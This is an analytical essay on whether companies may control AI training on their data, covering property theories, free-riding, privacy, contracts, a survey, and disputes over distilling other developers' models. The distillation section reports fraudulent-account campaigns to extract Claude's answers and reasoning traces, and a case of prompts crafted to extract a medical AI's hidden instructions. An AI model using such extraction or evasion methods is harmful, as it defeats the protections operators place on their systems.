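In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) defended private property but doubted that people could come to own something by mixing what they own with it. He asked whether pouring a can of his tomato juice into the sea would make him the sea's owner or just waste the juice. Birch mixed the restaurant list with billions of other pages. If mixing were enough, the firm would own a share of Birch's model, and so would everyone else whose pages were used. Nozick considered giving people only the value that their work adds, but thought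 nobody had devised a workable way to do it. This would be especially hard for an AI model, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of its value came from one list.

Modern followers of Locke put less weight on mixing labor with things. Law & Liberty's *Why Intellectual Property Rights?* bases property on productive work that creates value, and holds that this justifies intellectual property as much as any other kind. This answers the tomato juice example well, because the juice improved nothing. The firm's calls didn't change the bathroom doors, but they did produce a useful record of them, which is still on the firm's server after Birch copies it. A farmer who clears a field loses the harvest if someone else plants it. The firm loses nothing that directly, so a follower of Locke still has to explain why owning the record should include control over copies.

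Locke's condition that enough be left for others supports the firm's claim as long as it claims only its own list, because anyone else can phone the same restaurants. If it claimed the facts, a rival that had measured the same doors could no longer publish the results. Nozick argued similarly that someone who independently invents a patented device should be free to use it, and that the patent should expire around when somebody else would have had the idea. A rival could make the same phone calls in a few months, so on this reasoning the firm's right against copying should last only a few months.

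Nozick imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher leaves nobody worse off than if he had never made the drug. By the same reasoning, the lift repair company may keep its ten years of breakdown records to itself, even though nobody can now recreate them. This argument defends keeping the records secret, but it doesn't settle who may use them once a copy has got out.

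### Desert for investment

A company might accept that it doesn't own the facts in its database and still say that it deserves something for the money it spent:

1. People who produce something valuable at their own expense deserve a reward.
2. The company paid to gather data that AI developers find valuable.
3. A developer that trains on the data for free withholds the reward.
4. So the company deserves control over who trains on its data.

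The premises support rewarding the company, but they don't show that it should control the data. The philosopher Edwin Hettinger made this objection to intellectual property in general in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989). People can deserve a fee, a prize or public thanks without deserving property, and the reward should bear some relation to the work. If the restaurant firm spends $8,400 a year on phone calls and hosting, the power to forbid all training on its list for decades would be an odd reward.

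Hettinger also doubted that workers deserve the full market value of what they make, because that value depends partly on earlier people's work. Acton Institute (2007), a think tank that favours free markets, quotes him as calling the worker's share "a question of social policy" and replies that free exchange can, in principle, give every earlier contributor their due. This reply assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because the price depends on whether the law lets the firm forbid training. Birch might pay $5,000 for permission if it does, and will pay nothing if it doesn't. Both are free-market prices, so neither shows which rule the firm deserves.

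Another critic, Adam Mossoff, objects that Hettinger turned Locke's theory into one in which physical effort creates a proportional amount of economic value, according to Legal History Blog's *Mossoff on Locke and Marx* (2012). He may be right about Locke, but Hettinger's point about rewards doesn't depend on Locke. It applies to anyone who argues that paying for something gives them the right to decide who uses it.

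Investment is also a weak argument for a company's claim to data it got as a by-product. The lift repair company's engineers wrote down each breakdown because they needed the notes, and customers paid for the repairs. Reddit spent heavily on building its site and may deserve something for that, but it didn't pay anyone to write the posts.

### The complaint against free-riding

Companies often complain less about what they spent than about who else gained from it. The *New York Times*, for example, has argued that Perplexity's summaries of news articles free-ride on publishers' investment, as Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, report. The complaint can be set out in three steps:

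1. Anyone who benefits from something that others paid for should help to pay for it.
2. The developer benefits from data that the company paid for.
3. So a developer that pays nothing wrongs the company.

In *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2005) denies that people owe something for every benefit they get from others. Passers-by enjoy a neighbour's flowers, and an obscure shop picks up customers from the popular shop next door. Someone who would pay $100 for a copy of *Hamlet* gets one for far less, because publishers compete. Lemley argues that markets work as long as producers can cover their costs and make a reasonable profit, even if they aren't paid for all the benefit they provide.

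Jurcys and Fenwick describe creators' fear of a "tragedy of the commons", in which free use of published work leaves too little money for new work. The phrase originally described a shared pasture stripped bare by too many cattle. Lemley argues that copying can't use up information the way cattle use up grass. But he accepts that people may stop producing if rivals can copy their work cheaply and drive the price down. He therefore judges copying by whether the producer can still cover its costs, and the copier's gain matters only indirectly.

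The restaurant site earned $1,000 a month before the assistant appeared and $400 a month afterwards. Its phone calls and hosting cost $700 a month, so a $300 profit has become a $300 loss, and the firm will soon stop phoning. The firm has a real complaint under Lemley's test, and Birch could answer it by paying $300 a month plus a modest profit. If the site still earned $900 a month, the firm would have no such complaint, however rich Birch became. The lift repair company has no such complaint either, because it needs its file for repairs and would keep it whatever AI developers did.

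Lemley's argument is mainly economic, and some people will feel that it leaves something out. Suppose a coach company brings forty paying passengers a day to look at a gardener's flowers. The gardener loses nothing and would have planted them anyway, but many people would think it decent of the company to offer a share of the takings. That seems like good manners, but it is hard to argue that the gardener has a right to the money, having chosen to plant the flowers where everyone could see them.

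### Displacement by a rival built on one's own work

The restaurant firm's owners would probably say that what hurts is losing their business to a product made from their own work:

1. It is wrong to use someone's work, without permission, to take away their living.
2. Birch built its assistant partly from the firm's list.
3. The assistant took the firm's visitors.
4. So Birch wronged the firm.

Taking away someone's customers isn't wrong in itself. When Nozick discusses how acquiring property can harm others, he explicitly excludes the harm to a seller whose new competitor makes the same goods. If Birch had hired its own staff to phone the restaurants, the firm would have lost the same visitors and closed just as soon, and hardly anyone would say that Birch had wronged it. So the loss can't make the copying wrong. By copying, Birch avoided paying for the calls, so the complaint is about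 free-riding, in the one situation where Lemley takes it seriously.

This also suggests that Birch owes the firm what it would have cost Birch to make the calls itself, perhaps $700 a month. If Birch paid that much, it would have no advantage over an honest competitor. The firm might still close, but only because customers preferred a competitor.

A single novelist has a weaker case against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot would compete with her just as well if the developer had left her book out. Novelists as a group have a stronger case, because the chatbot would write much worse novels if it had been trained on none of their books. Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution concerns a harm that authors suffer together, a market full of what Mass Law Blog calls "close-enough substitutes". A fund that developers paid into could compensate all of them, while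 a right for each novelist to refuse the use of her books would help little unless nearly all of them used it.

### Copying in order to learn

Defenders of AI training often say that a model only does what readers do. Lemley and his co-author Bryan Casey give a careful version of this argument in *Fair Learning* (2021). They are writing about copyright, but their reasoning also works as a moral argument:

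1. Everyone is free to learn facts, ideas and patterns of language from other people's work.
2. A person can do this by reading, but a machine-learning system has to copy the whole work first.
3. Someone who copies a work only to learn what is free to everyone takes nothing that belongs to its owner.
4. So copying in order to learn is generally fair.

One of their examples is a developer who needs photographs of stop signs to teach a self-driving car to recognise them. The developer doesn't care how the photographer chose the light. Birch is in much the same position, since it wanted only the door widths from the restaurant list.

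But Lemley and Casey accept two limits to their argument. A system trained to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande uses what is creative in her work and competes with her, so its developer's use is harder to defend. They also wouldn't normally excuse copying a competitor's whole training dataset, because such a dataset is valuable for training. They think it is reasonable to require a developer to license a comprehensive database where it can. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a photographer who took one of the ten million pictures in a dataset than against the company that assembled the dataset for training.

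Their case was partly practical. In 2021 they saw no plausible way to license data from millions of separate owners, so a right to refuse would have stopped the training without getting anyone paid. By April 2026, rightsholders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals, according to Jurcys and Fenwick, so developers can evidently pay large publishers. The problem remains for someone with a few posts or photographs because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain, AI developers won't deal with anyone as small as an individual creator.

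The comparison with human readers can also work against AI companies. University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* points out that people forget most of what they read and can't write hundreds of novels a minute. If learning excuses a company that copies pirated books, it should excuse a person even more. Lemley and Casey would extend their argument to some human copying, such as scientists photocopying journal articles for the data in them. But few people think a student may download a pirated textbook because she wants only the ideas in it. Although learning is a good defense of what a developer did with the data, it does little to justify how the developer got it.

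Some philosophers deny that training resembles human learning in the way that matters morally. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) concludes that AI image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, argues that human artists are responsible for how they use each other's work. We can blame a plagiarist and praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer, but we can't praise or blame a model. He considers the reply that we can blame the model's developer instead, and worries that responsibility might then spread across too many people. But courts and companies often divide responsibility among many people. Even if nobody were responsible for what a model learns, it isn't clear why that would give an artist a right to forbid the training, let alone give that right to the company that hosts the artist's work.

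James McIntyre, whose work Bozenhard criticises, argues in the host's favour that a website's owner may ban AI crawlers while letting people read, just as an art gallery may ban cameras while letting visitors look at the pictures. This seems right, but the gallery's ban applies only in its own rooms and doesn't stop anyone from using a photograph that somebody else took. The comparison therefore supports the restaurant firm's right to keep bots off its servers, but not a right to control copies that are already elsewhere.

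Bozenhard objects that McIntyre's argument leaves artists unprotected from whoever displays their work. Meta, for example, trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out.

### Whether the company is the right claimant

Most of the arguments for the company assume that it did the work or paid for it. That assumption is usually fair when employees made the data. Locke counted the turf his servant cut as his own property, and the restaurant firm paid its callers to make the list. Users have no such agreement with a platform, and many other datasets have several makers.

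OECD's *From co-generated data to generative AI* (2024) examines six cases of data that several parties produce together. In one, BMW makes the connected cars that collect the data, but the rental company Europcar owns the cars. The lift repair company's file has a similar history. Building owners bought the lifts and reported the faults, passengers wore out the doors, and engineers wrote the notes. Each group's contribution was necessary for the file to exist. If that were enough for ownership, the file would have hundreds of owners, and any of them could veto its use.

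The technologist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that companies should pay people for what they contribute online. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018), where they treat data as labour. In their view, users supply something that platforms need, but each user is too weak to bargain over it, like a factory worker without a union. They therefore want data unions that could negotiate for many users at once and threaten to withhold the users' data.

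The argument depends on users' weak bargaining position and not on how hard they try, so the objection that uploading a holiday photo doesn't feel like work isn't decisive. A bigger problem is how little each user would receive. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Reddit has more than 100 million daily users, so an equal split would give each of them less than 60 cents a year. Even if one user in fifty wrote everything worth training on, each of those writers would get less than $30 a year. Book authors do much better. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that HarperCollins licenses books for AI training at $5,000 a title and gives the author half.

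Users can have a claim even if each would receive only a small sum, though they would have to pursue it together. If Reddit says that a developer should pay for the work behind the posts, its users can ask for part of Google's $60 million on the same ground. Reddit could fairly keep some of the money for running the site, though volunteers do much of the moderating.

### The norms under which people shared the data

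Some people would object to AI training even if they were paid. Suppose a woman describes her epilepsy on a forum for patients, and a developer trains a model on her posts. She might object because she wrote them for other patients, not because she wants a share of the profits.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains this kind of objection in *Privacy in Context* (2010), arguing that information should be passed on only in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms under which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer.

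Nissenbaum treats a new use of data as suspect if it breaks the norms of the setting where the data was shared, but she allows that the use may be justified if it serves the values of that setting better than the old practice did. For example, training a model on posts from an epilepsy forum might be justified if the model helps doctors recognise rare seizures, but would not be if it helps insurers guess who has epilepsy.

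Nissenbaum's argument doesn't depend on who owns the posts, so it does little to support the platforms' claim. If training on the posts breaks the forum's norms, it does so whether the developer scraped them or bought them from the forum. The platform's permission changes who gets paid, but the patient's words are still used in a way she didn't expect.

In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the main principles of privacy law, including consent, transparency and limits on using data for new purposes. They also reject the common defence that public data is free to take. Being seen by your neighbours at the pharmacy doesn't mean you have agreed to let a company record every visit for ten years.

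Search engines, archives and much research depend on scraping, as Solove and Hartzog acknowledge. Their argument is best read as a case for privacy rules that cover scrapers, rather than a ban on scraping personal data. Because it applies only to data about people, it gives Reddit a good reason to keep bots away from posts about its users' health, but doesn't help the lift company protect facts about door motors. It also makes Reddit more like a guardian of those posts than their owner, so Reddit may keep scrapers away from the posts but may not sell the posts to them.

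### The contract framing as a moral position

Under the contract framing, none of this matters unless someone made a promise:

1. People who freely make a promise ought to keep it.
2. If a developer promised not to train on some data, it is therefore wrong for the developer to train on it.
3. If a developer made no promise, it has done nothing wrong.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried gives the best-known defence of promises as the basis of contract in *Contract as Promise* (1981). He argues that someone who makes a promise freely and deliberately invites another person's trust, and abuses that trust by breaking the promise. A broken promise gives a company a firmer claim than labour or desert does, because nobody has to work out who made the data or how much of its value each contributor added.

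The parties can also put a price on training. Suppose the restaurant firm sells its list for $2,000 without training rights and $5,000 with them. A hospital that pays $2,000 and trains anyway has taken a permission that costs $3,000 without paying for it. The firm can object to that without showing that its list is original or that it lost any visitors.

Some economically minded lawyers think the hospital may break its promise as long as it pays for the damage, an idea called **efficient breach**. Suppose training saves the hospital $10,000 and costs the firm $500. If the hospital trains and pays the firm $500, the firm is no worse off and the hospital is $9,500 better off, a gain that would be lost if the hospital had to keep its promise.

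But the hospital could have bought permission. It would then have been $7,000 better off and the firm $2,500 better off, for the same total of $9,500. Compared with that deal, the breach creates no extra wealth and only moves $2,500 from the firm to the hospital. Fried thought that people who break a promise should hand over the equivalent of what they promised, which here looks closer to $3,000 than to $500. The argument for efficient breach is more persuasive when getting permission would be slow or expensive, but it still assumes that the hospital pays for the firm's loss. Losses from training are so hard to prove that the hospital might pay nothing, and it is hard to remove the list from a trained model if the firm loses more than expected.

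The hospital negotiated its contract, but most people agree to terms they have never read and couldn't change. The law professor Margaret Jane Radin argues in *Boilerplate* (2013) that this is not the kind of consent that makes a promise binding. She also argues that companies can use standard terms to take away rights that legislatures gave the public. Judge Alsup's objection to X's ban on scraping was similar.

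Radin's argument is a much better defense for users than for AI developers. A teenager who joins a forum has no lawyer and can't strike out the clause that licenses her posts. She can refuse to join, but that may cut her off from all her friends. An AI developer has lawyers, chooses which sites to copy and can afford to offer money for an exception. If it clicks "I agree", it has little basis for claiming that it had no chance to consider the terms. The same user agreement may therefore place a stronger moral obligation on a developer that scrapes the site than on the people who wrote the posts. This reasoning doesn't cover a developer that never accepted the agreement, since it hasn't promised to follow the terms even if it has read them.

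The weakest part of the contract framing is its claim that a developer does no wrong unless it breaks a promise. The hackers who said they had stolen Mercor's files had promised Mercor nothing, but taking the files would still be wrong. A defender of the framing could say that the wrong was breaking into Mercor's computers, but would then be admitting that people can wrongly take data without breaking an agreement. The patient on the epilepsy forum also has no contract with the developer, and it would be strange if her only complaint could be about the forum's terms of service.

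### A survey of practitioners and the public

Most people seem to reject the view that data is free to use unless someone has promised otherwise. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 practitioners (AI researchers and industry professionals) and 212 members of the public on whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

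| | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Against training without consent | 64% | 90% |
| In favour | 31% | 4% |
| Average answer | 2.21 | 1.39 |

The sample was not random. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people swap surveys. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply, so the 90% shouldn't be read as a figure for any country.

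Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners see licensing as slow and expensive, and that their careers may benefit from easier access to data. If so, the 64% is more striking than the 90%, because most practitioners opposed a practice that helps people in their field.

The question didn't specify whose consent a company should need. Loakman and Lin present the result as support for copyright holders, but someone thinking about their own Instagram photos probably meant their own consent, not Instagram's. The examples were posts, documents and videos, and the same people might feel differently about a list of bathroom doors. The question also didn't mention payment, so we can't tell how many of those who said no would have accepted training without consent in return for a fee.

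Nissenbaum's argument depends partly on what people expect when they share something, and the survey is evidence of those expectations. Few respondents seem to think that posting something in public amounts to offering it for AI training, although a majority can be wrong about what is fair.

### Exclusion, payment or neither

The best arguments for a right to exclude concern what a developer promised, whose servers it used, and what people expected when they shared something personal. They have little to do with owning the data. Arguments about work and money mostly support payment instead.

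| Argument | What it supports | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knowingly promised not to train | Exclusion, but only of whoever promised | The company that received the promise |
| A host controls its own servers | Exclusion from the servers, but not from copies elsewhere | Whoever runs the site |
| Training breaks the norms under which people shared the data | Exclusion, unless the new use is justified | The people the data describes, or a company acting for them |
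| Productive labour creates ownership | At most, a short period of exclusion from a whole collection | Whoever did the work or paid for it |
| Investment deserves a reward | Payment | A company that spent money specifically on the data |
| Free-riding leaves the producer unable to cover its costs | Payment | The producer |
| A rival copied the work and displaced its maker | Payment | The company, or creators as a group |
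| Data is a form of labour | Payment | Users, probably through a union |
| The developer benefited, but the producer still covers its costs | Neither | Nobody |
| A rival gathered its own data and won the customers | Neither | Nobody |

This means Birch owes the restaurant firm money but didn't need its permission to use the facts. The firm may still block Birch's bots from its site. The patient on the epilepsy forum can object to the training itself, and the forum can't waive her objection by selling a licence.

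A right to payment also requires someone other than the company to set the price. If the restaurant firm could charge Birch whatever it liked, it could in effect refuse by asking for a billion dollars. The songwriter's fee avoids this problem because the law sets it, but nobody has set one for a list of bathroom doors.

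## Training on another AI company's outputs

AI developers usually defend their right to train on other companies' data, but most forbid anyone to train a competing model on their own models' outputs. Disputes over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, test whether developers accept the same rules for their models' outputs as for the data they train on.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

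Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap model that can advise lift engineers. It sends 100,000 questions, such as why a door might jam only in the afternoon, to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then trains its own model (the student) on the questions and answers, much as it would on text from the web. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the student can also learn ways to work through a problem and apply them to faults that weren't among the questions.

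The teacher can also score several of the student's answers against a rubric. Further training then makes the student more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

Neither method requires the teacher model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built from the weights of Meta's Llama and answers from ChatGPT.

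### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that the company called fraudulent.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, and censorship-safe answers to political questions |
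| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without distilling anything, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts and shared payment methods. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

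The post describes this evidence but does not include the logs, so outsiders can't check it. Other accounts describe similar conduct. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had got round its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. How much the developers gained is less clear, and Just Security accepts that this is difficult to measure from outside.

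According to Variant's *License to Distill*, a White House official said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. In June, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment, and quote a Chinese AI expert who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

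Not every Chinese developer seems to have taken part, and the practice is not limited to China. In 2023, ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models, which slowed its progress, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Elon Musk testified this year that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tishler (2026) in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

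### Copyright in text that nobody wrote

A distiller copies the teacher model's answers, but US copyright requires a human author. By March 2026, the Supreme Court had declined to review the ruling that confirmed this. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) compares the distiller to a student who takes notes at a professor's public lectures and builds a course from them. The comparison fits a customer who pays for Claude openly better than a developer who opened thousands of accounts under false names.

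Anthropic could try to claim copyright in the model's weights or training data instead of the answers, but Variant sees little promise in either. The distiller never sees the weights, and most of the training data belongs to other people. Anthropic's own terms also assign any rights in the answers to the user. The ban on circumventing access controls is no easier to use, because it covers only controls that protect copyrighted work.

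If the answers were protected by copyright, the *Ross* ruling would greatly help Anthropic, because a distilled chatbot competes with the original much as Ross competed with Westlaw. Variant, a venture capital firm that wants distillation to remain possible, argues that Anthropic would be attacking the fair use defence it relies on when authors sue it. That seems only partly right. Anthropic could consistently argue that a distilled copy of Claude replaces Claude, while Claude doesn't replace the novels it was trained on.

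### What an account holder promises

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services "to train competing AI models". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have similar clauses. Customers click to accept Anthropic's terms when they open an account, so the company can easily prove notice and assent. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley (2025) wrote that no developer had yet sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms.

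Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce the clauses, partly because of preemption. A developer that owns no copyright in an answer is using a contract to stop people from copying it. Judge Alsup refused to let X do that with its users' posts, and X had not even assigned the posts to the people it wanted to restrain. Anthropic could reply that most courts still follow *ProCD*, and that its business customers pay for what they get, unlike visitors to X's website. It might also argue that text without an author is not the kind of work that copyright law covers.

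Making these arguments would be awkward for Anthropic, which has argued that copyright law overrides Reddit's user agreement. Variant explains that no formal rule stops a company from taking opposite positions in two cases if it did not win with the first position. But a ruling that enforced Anthropic's clause would give Reddit a useful precedent.

Competition law raises a separate problem for bans on distillation. A company may generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it sells to everyone on the condition that buyers don't compete with it. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a case against LinkedIn proceed on roughly that theory, because LinkedIn had allegedly given companies access to its data only if they promised not to build competing products. A distiller challenging such a condition would have to prove that it harms competition as a whole, which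 is hard if the distiller can turn to another model. Meta, for example, dropped its ban in 2024 on using Llama's outputs to train other models.

Even an enforceable clause would not bind someone who has no contract with Anthropic and trains on answers a Claude user has posted online. If a developer buys saved answers from a reseller, Anthropic has a contract claim against the reseller but would struggle to extend it to the developer unless the two worked together. Such a claim is even harder to extend to a third company that distils the distilled model, and that company does not need an account with Anthropic. Variant says that Thinking Machines, a US developer, did this with open Chinese models when it made its Inkling model.

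Anthropic's rules on access are legally stronger because they apply regardless of what anyone does with the answers. They forbid customers to give false information, resell access or evade its protections. But Anthropic would have to prove a loss caused by the false accounts themselves, not by the training that followed.

### Reverse engineering a product open to customers

A distiller can say that it bought answers on the open market and merely studied how the product behaves, which trade secret law allows.

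The weights and training methods are probably secrets, but the distiller obtains neither. Tishler sets out the argument that the secret is what the model has learned, and that its owner releases this only through controlled access. The most helpful precedent for a developer is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. A federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect more quotes than any human could might be an improper way to acquire the database behind them, even though anyone could look up individual quotes.

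Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this to distillation, but the cases differ in an important way. The quotes were pieces of Compulife's secret database, so someone who collected enough of them had a copy of much of it. Sixteen million answers from Claude do not add up to a copy of Claude's weights. They help another developer build a different model that behaves similarly, which is more like designing a product after using a competitor's many times.

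Anthropic has a better claim over reasoning that it hides. It says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes such traces harder to extract. This restriction would also help Anthropic show that it took reasonable measures to keep the traces secret.

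Using false accounts weakens the reverse engineering defence because the federal Act lists misrepresentation among improper means, but the plaintiff must still identify a secret. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, accused the Canadian company Pathway Medical of using carefully worded prompts to extract its system's hidden instructions. Pathway called this lawful reverse engineering through a public interface, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the case ended after another company bought Pathway, leaving that question open.

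LinkedIn's claim against hiQ under the anti-hacking law failed, but Anthropic may have a stronger one because Claude's paid services are not open to everyone. Variant notes that courts have accepted that someone who returns through fake accounts after a ban is accessing a computer without authorisation. Anthropic would still need to show at least $5,000 in qualifying losses. If the defendant is in China, Anthropic may also be unable to enforce a judgment it wins.

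### What Washington has done

Congress had not passed a law aimed at distillation by mid-November 2026, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged it to act. One bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to publish a list of foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026). A House committee approved the bill in April. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing computer-fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against campaigns on this scale.

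The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is a security measure that, as introduced, would protect closed-source, American-owned models from foreign adversaries. It would not give AI companies general ownership of their outputs. It also would not cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models or help a company such as Reddit.

Other action in the second half of 2026 has been limited. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a week later, members of both parties proposed federal guidance on defending against distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report made a nonbinding recommendation to impose costs on "illicit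 extraction".

### If scraping is learning, so is distillation

Many people met Anthropic's accusations with jokes about its own training data. "They robbed the robbers," one Reddit user wrote, in a comment quoted by Tangermann, in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*. The charge of hypocrisy rests on a serious argument:

1. A developer may train on pages that others made available, without their permission, because training is a form of learning.
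2. A developer that trains on another model's answers is learning in the same way.
3. So if developers may train on scraped pages, their rivals may train on their models' answers.

The second step is hard to dispute as a description of training, because the software adjusts weights in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". A developer that objects to its rivals' conduct must therefore object to something other than the training. The table compares Reddit's allegations about Anthropic with Anthropic's allegations about the Chinese developers.

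| | Anthropic and Reddit | The Chinese developers and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Bots visited public pages after Anthropic said it had blocked them | About 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent |
| Agreement | Terms that Reddit says visitors accept by using the site | Terms that customers accept when they sign up |
| Payment | None | Probably some, as Anthropic mentions shared payment methods |
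| Product | A general-purpose assistant | Models that compete directly with Claude |

**Fake accounts.** Lying to get something can wrong its owner even if using it would otherwise be fine. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is a good objection to what the three developers did, but it doesn't apply to a distiller that opens one account in its own name. Reddit says that Anthropic misled the public about its bots, but its objection is weaker because Anthropic needed no false identity to reach posts that anyone could read. LinkedIn could make the full objection against hiQ, whose contractors logged in with fake profiles.

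Anthropic has a stronger contract claim than Reddit against anyone who opened an account, because account holders clicked to accept its terms, while Reddit has to argue that a bot agreed to its terms by visiting the site. This advantage is smaller against a developer that bought access from a reseller, since the reseller may have been the one who clicked. Reddit could remove most of Anthropic's advantage by putting its posts behind a login.

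**Direct competition.** A distilled model does the same job as the model it was trained on, while Claude replaces only part of what people do on Reddit. The restaurant firm could object to direct competition as strongly as Anthropic, but the complaint is serious for either only if it can no longer cover its costs. Tishler cites reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop and DeepSeek's R1 about $6 million in marginal computing. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the R1 figure leaves out earlier research. Still, if rivals could reproduce each new model for a small fraction of its cost, its developer might struggle to pay for the next one. Anthropic would have to show that this is happening and that the fees it charges for answers don't make up for the loss.

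Anthropic warns that distilled models may lose the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computers. Just Security argues that the US government may act on this risk regardless of how American developers have behaved. Reddit has no comparable argument, though its concern for users' privacy is also about harm to other people. But the security argument doesn't establish who owns Claude's answers. It would apply just as strongly if Anthropic had sold them all to DeepSeek, and it would hardly apply to xAI.

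### An inconsistent accuser can still be right

Anthropic's claim that MiniMax used false accounts can be accurate even if Anthropic broke rules itself when it obtained books or Reddit posts. The accused companies can be inconsistent too. According to Variant, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights for others to download, but its licence requires large companies that sell access to AI models to negotiate a separate agreement.

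A developer's inconsistency is a reason not to take its word for what is fair, but it doesn't show which of its positions to reject. An author who thinks distillation without permission is wrong could conclude from the same inconsistency that scraping books and posts is wrong too.

A developer could consistently hold that anyone may learn from material they obtained without lying or stealing. That rule would forbid both the false accounts that Anthropic describes and Anthropic's own downloads of pirated books. It would allow bots to collect public pages, at least until the site's owner blocked them. But it would also allow an honest customer to pay for Claude and train a competing model on its answers, which Anthropic's terms forbid. To defend that ban, Anthropic has to argue that a customer who promises not to train on Claude's answers must keep that promise, even if Anthropic does not own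 the answers. Reddit makes the same argument about its users' posts.

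## Checking training rights before acquiring a dataset

Dogwood was free to train on the restaurant facts it bought from Alder, but it would have faced more legal risk if Alder had sold it the lift repair company's secret file or a folder of someone else's articles. Careful buyers therefore check the agreements behind a dataset before they pay for it or train on it. These checks, called contract diligence, matter most when an archive mixes many people's material, and AI developers now buy many such archives.

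### The trade in closed companies' archives

A startup that closes leaves behind its code, emails and years of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Developers want these records to train AI agents, which carry out office tasks on their own. According to a Chinese newswire report, 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), the records of a single fault can show how it was fixed from start to finish. For a broken login, they can include a ticket, the engineers' discussion in Slack, an email with the answer and a change to the code. Developers also use archives to build simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning gyms, where agents practise.

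SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, launched a service for selling their data in April 2026. It had handled nearly 100 such deals over the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* reports that founders recovered a little over $1 million in all, which suggests that most deals were near the bottom of that range. By October the service had handled more than 150 deals. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Keelan Miskell, who got about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its workspace data.

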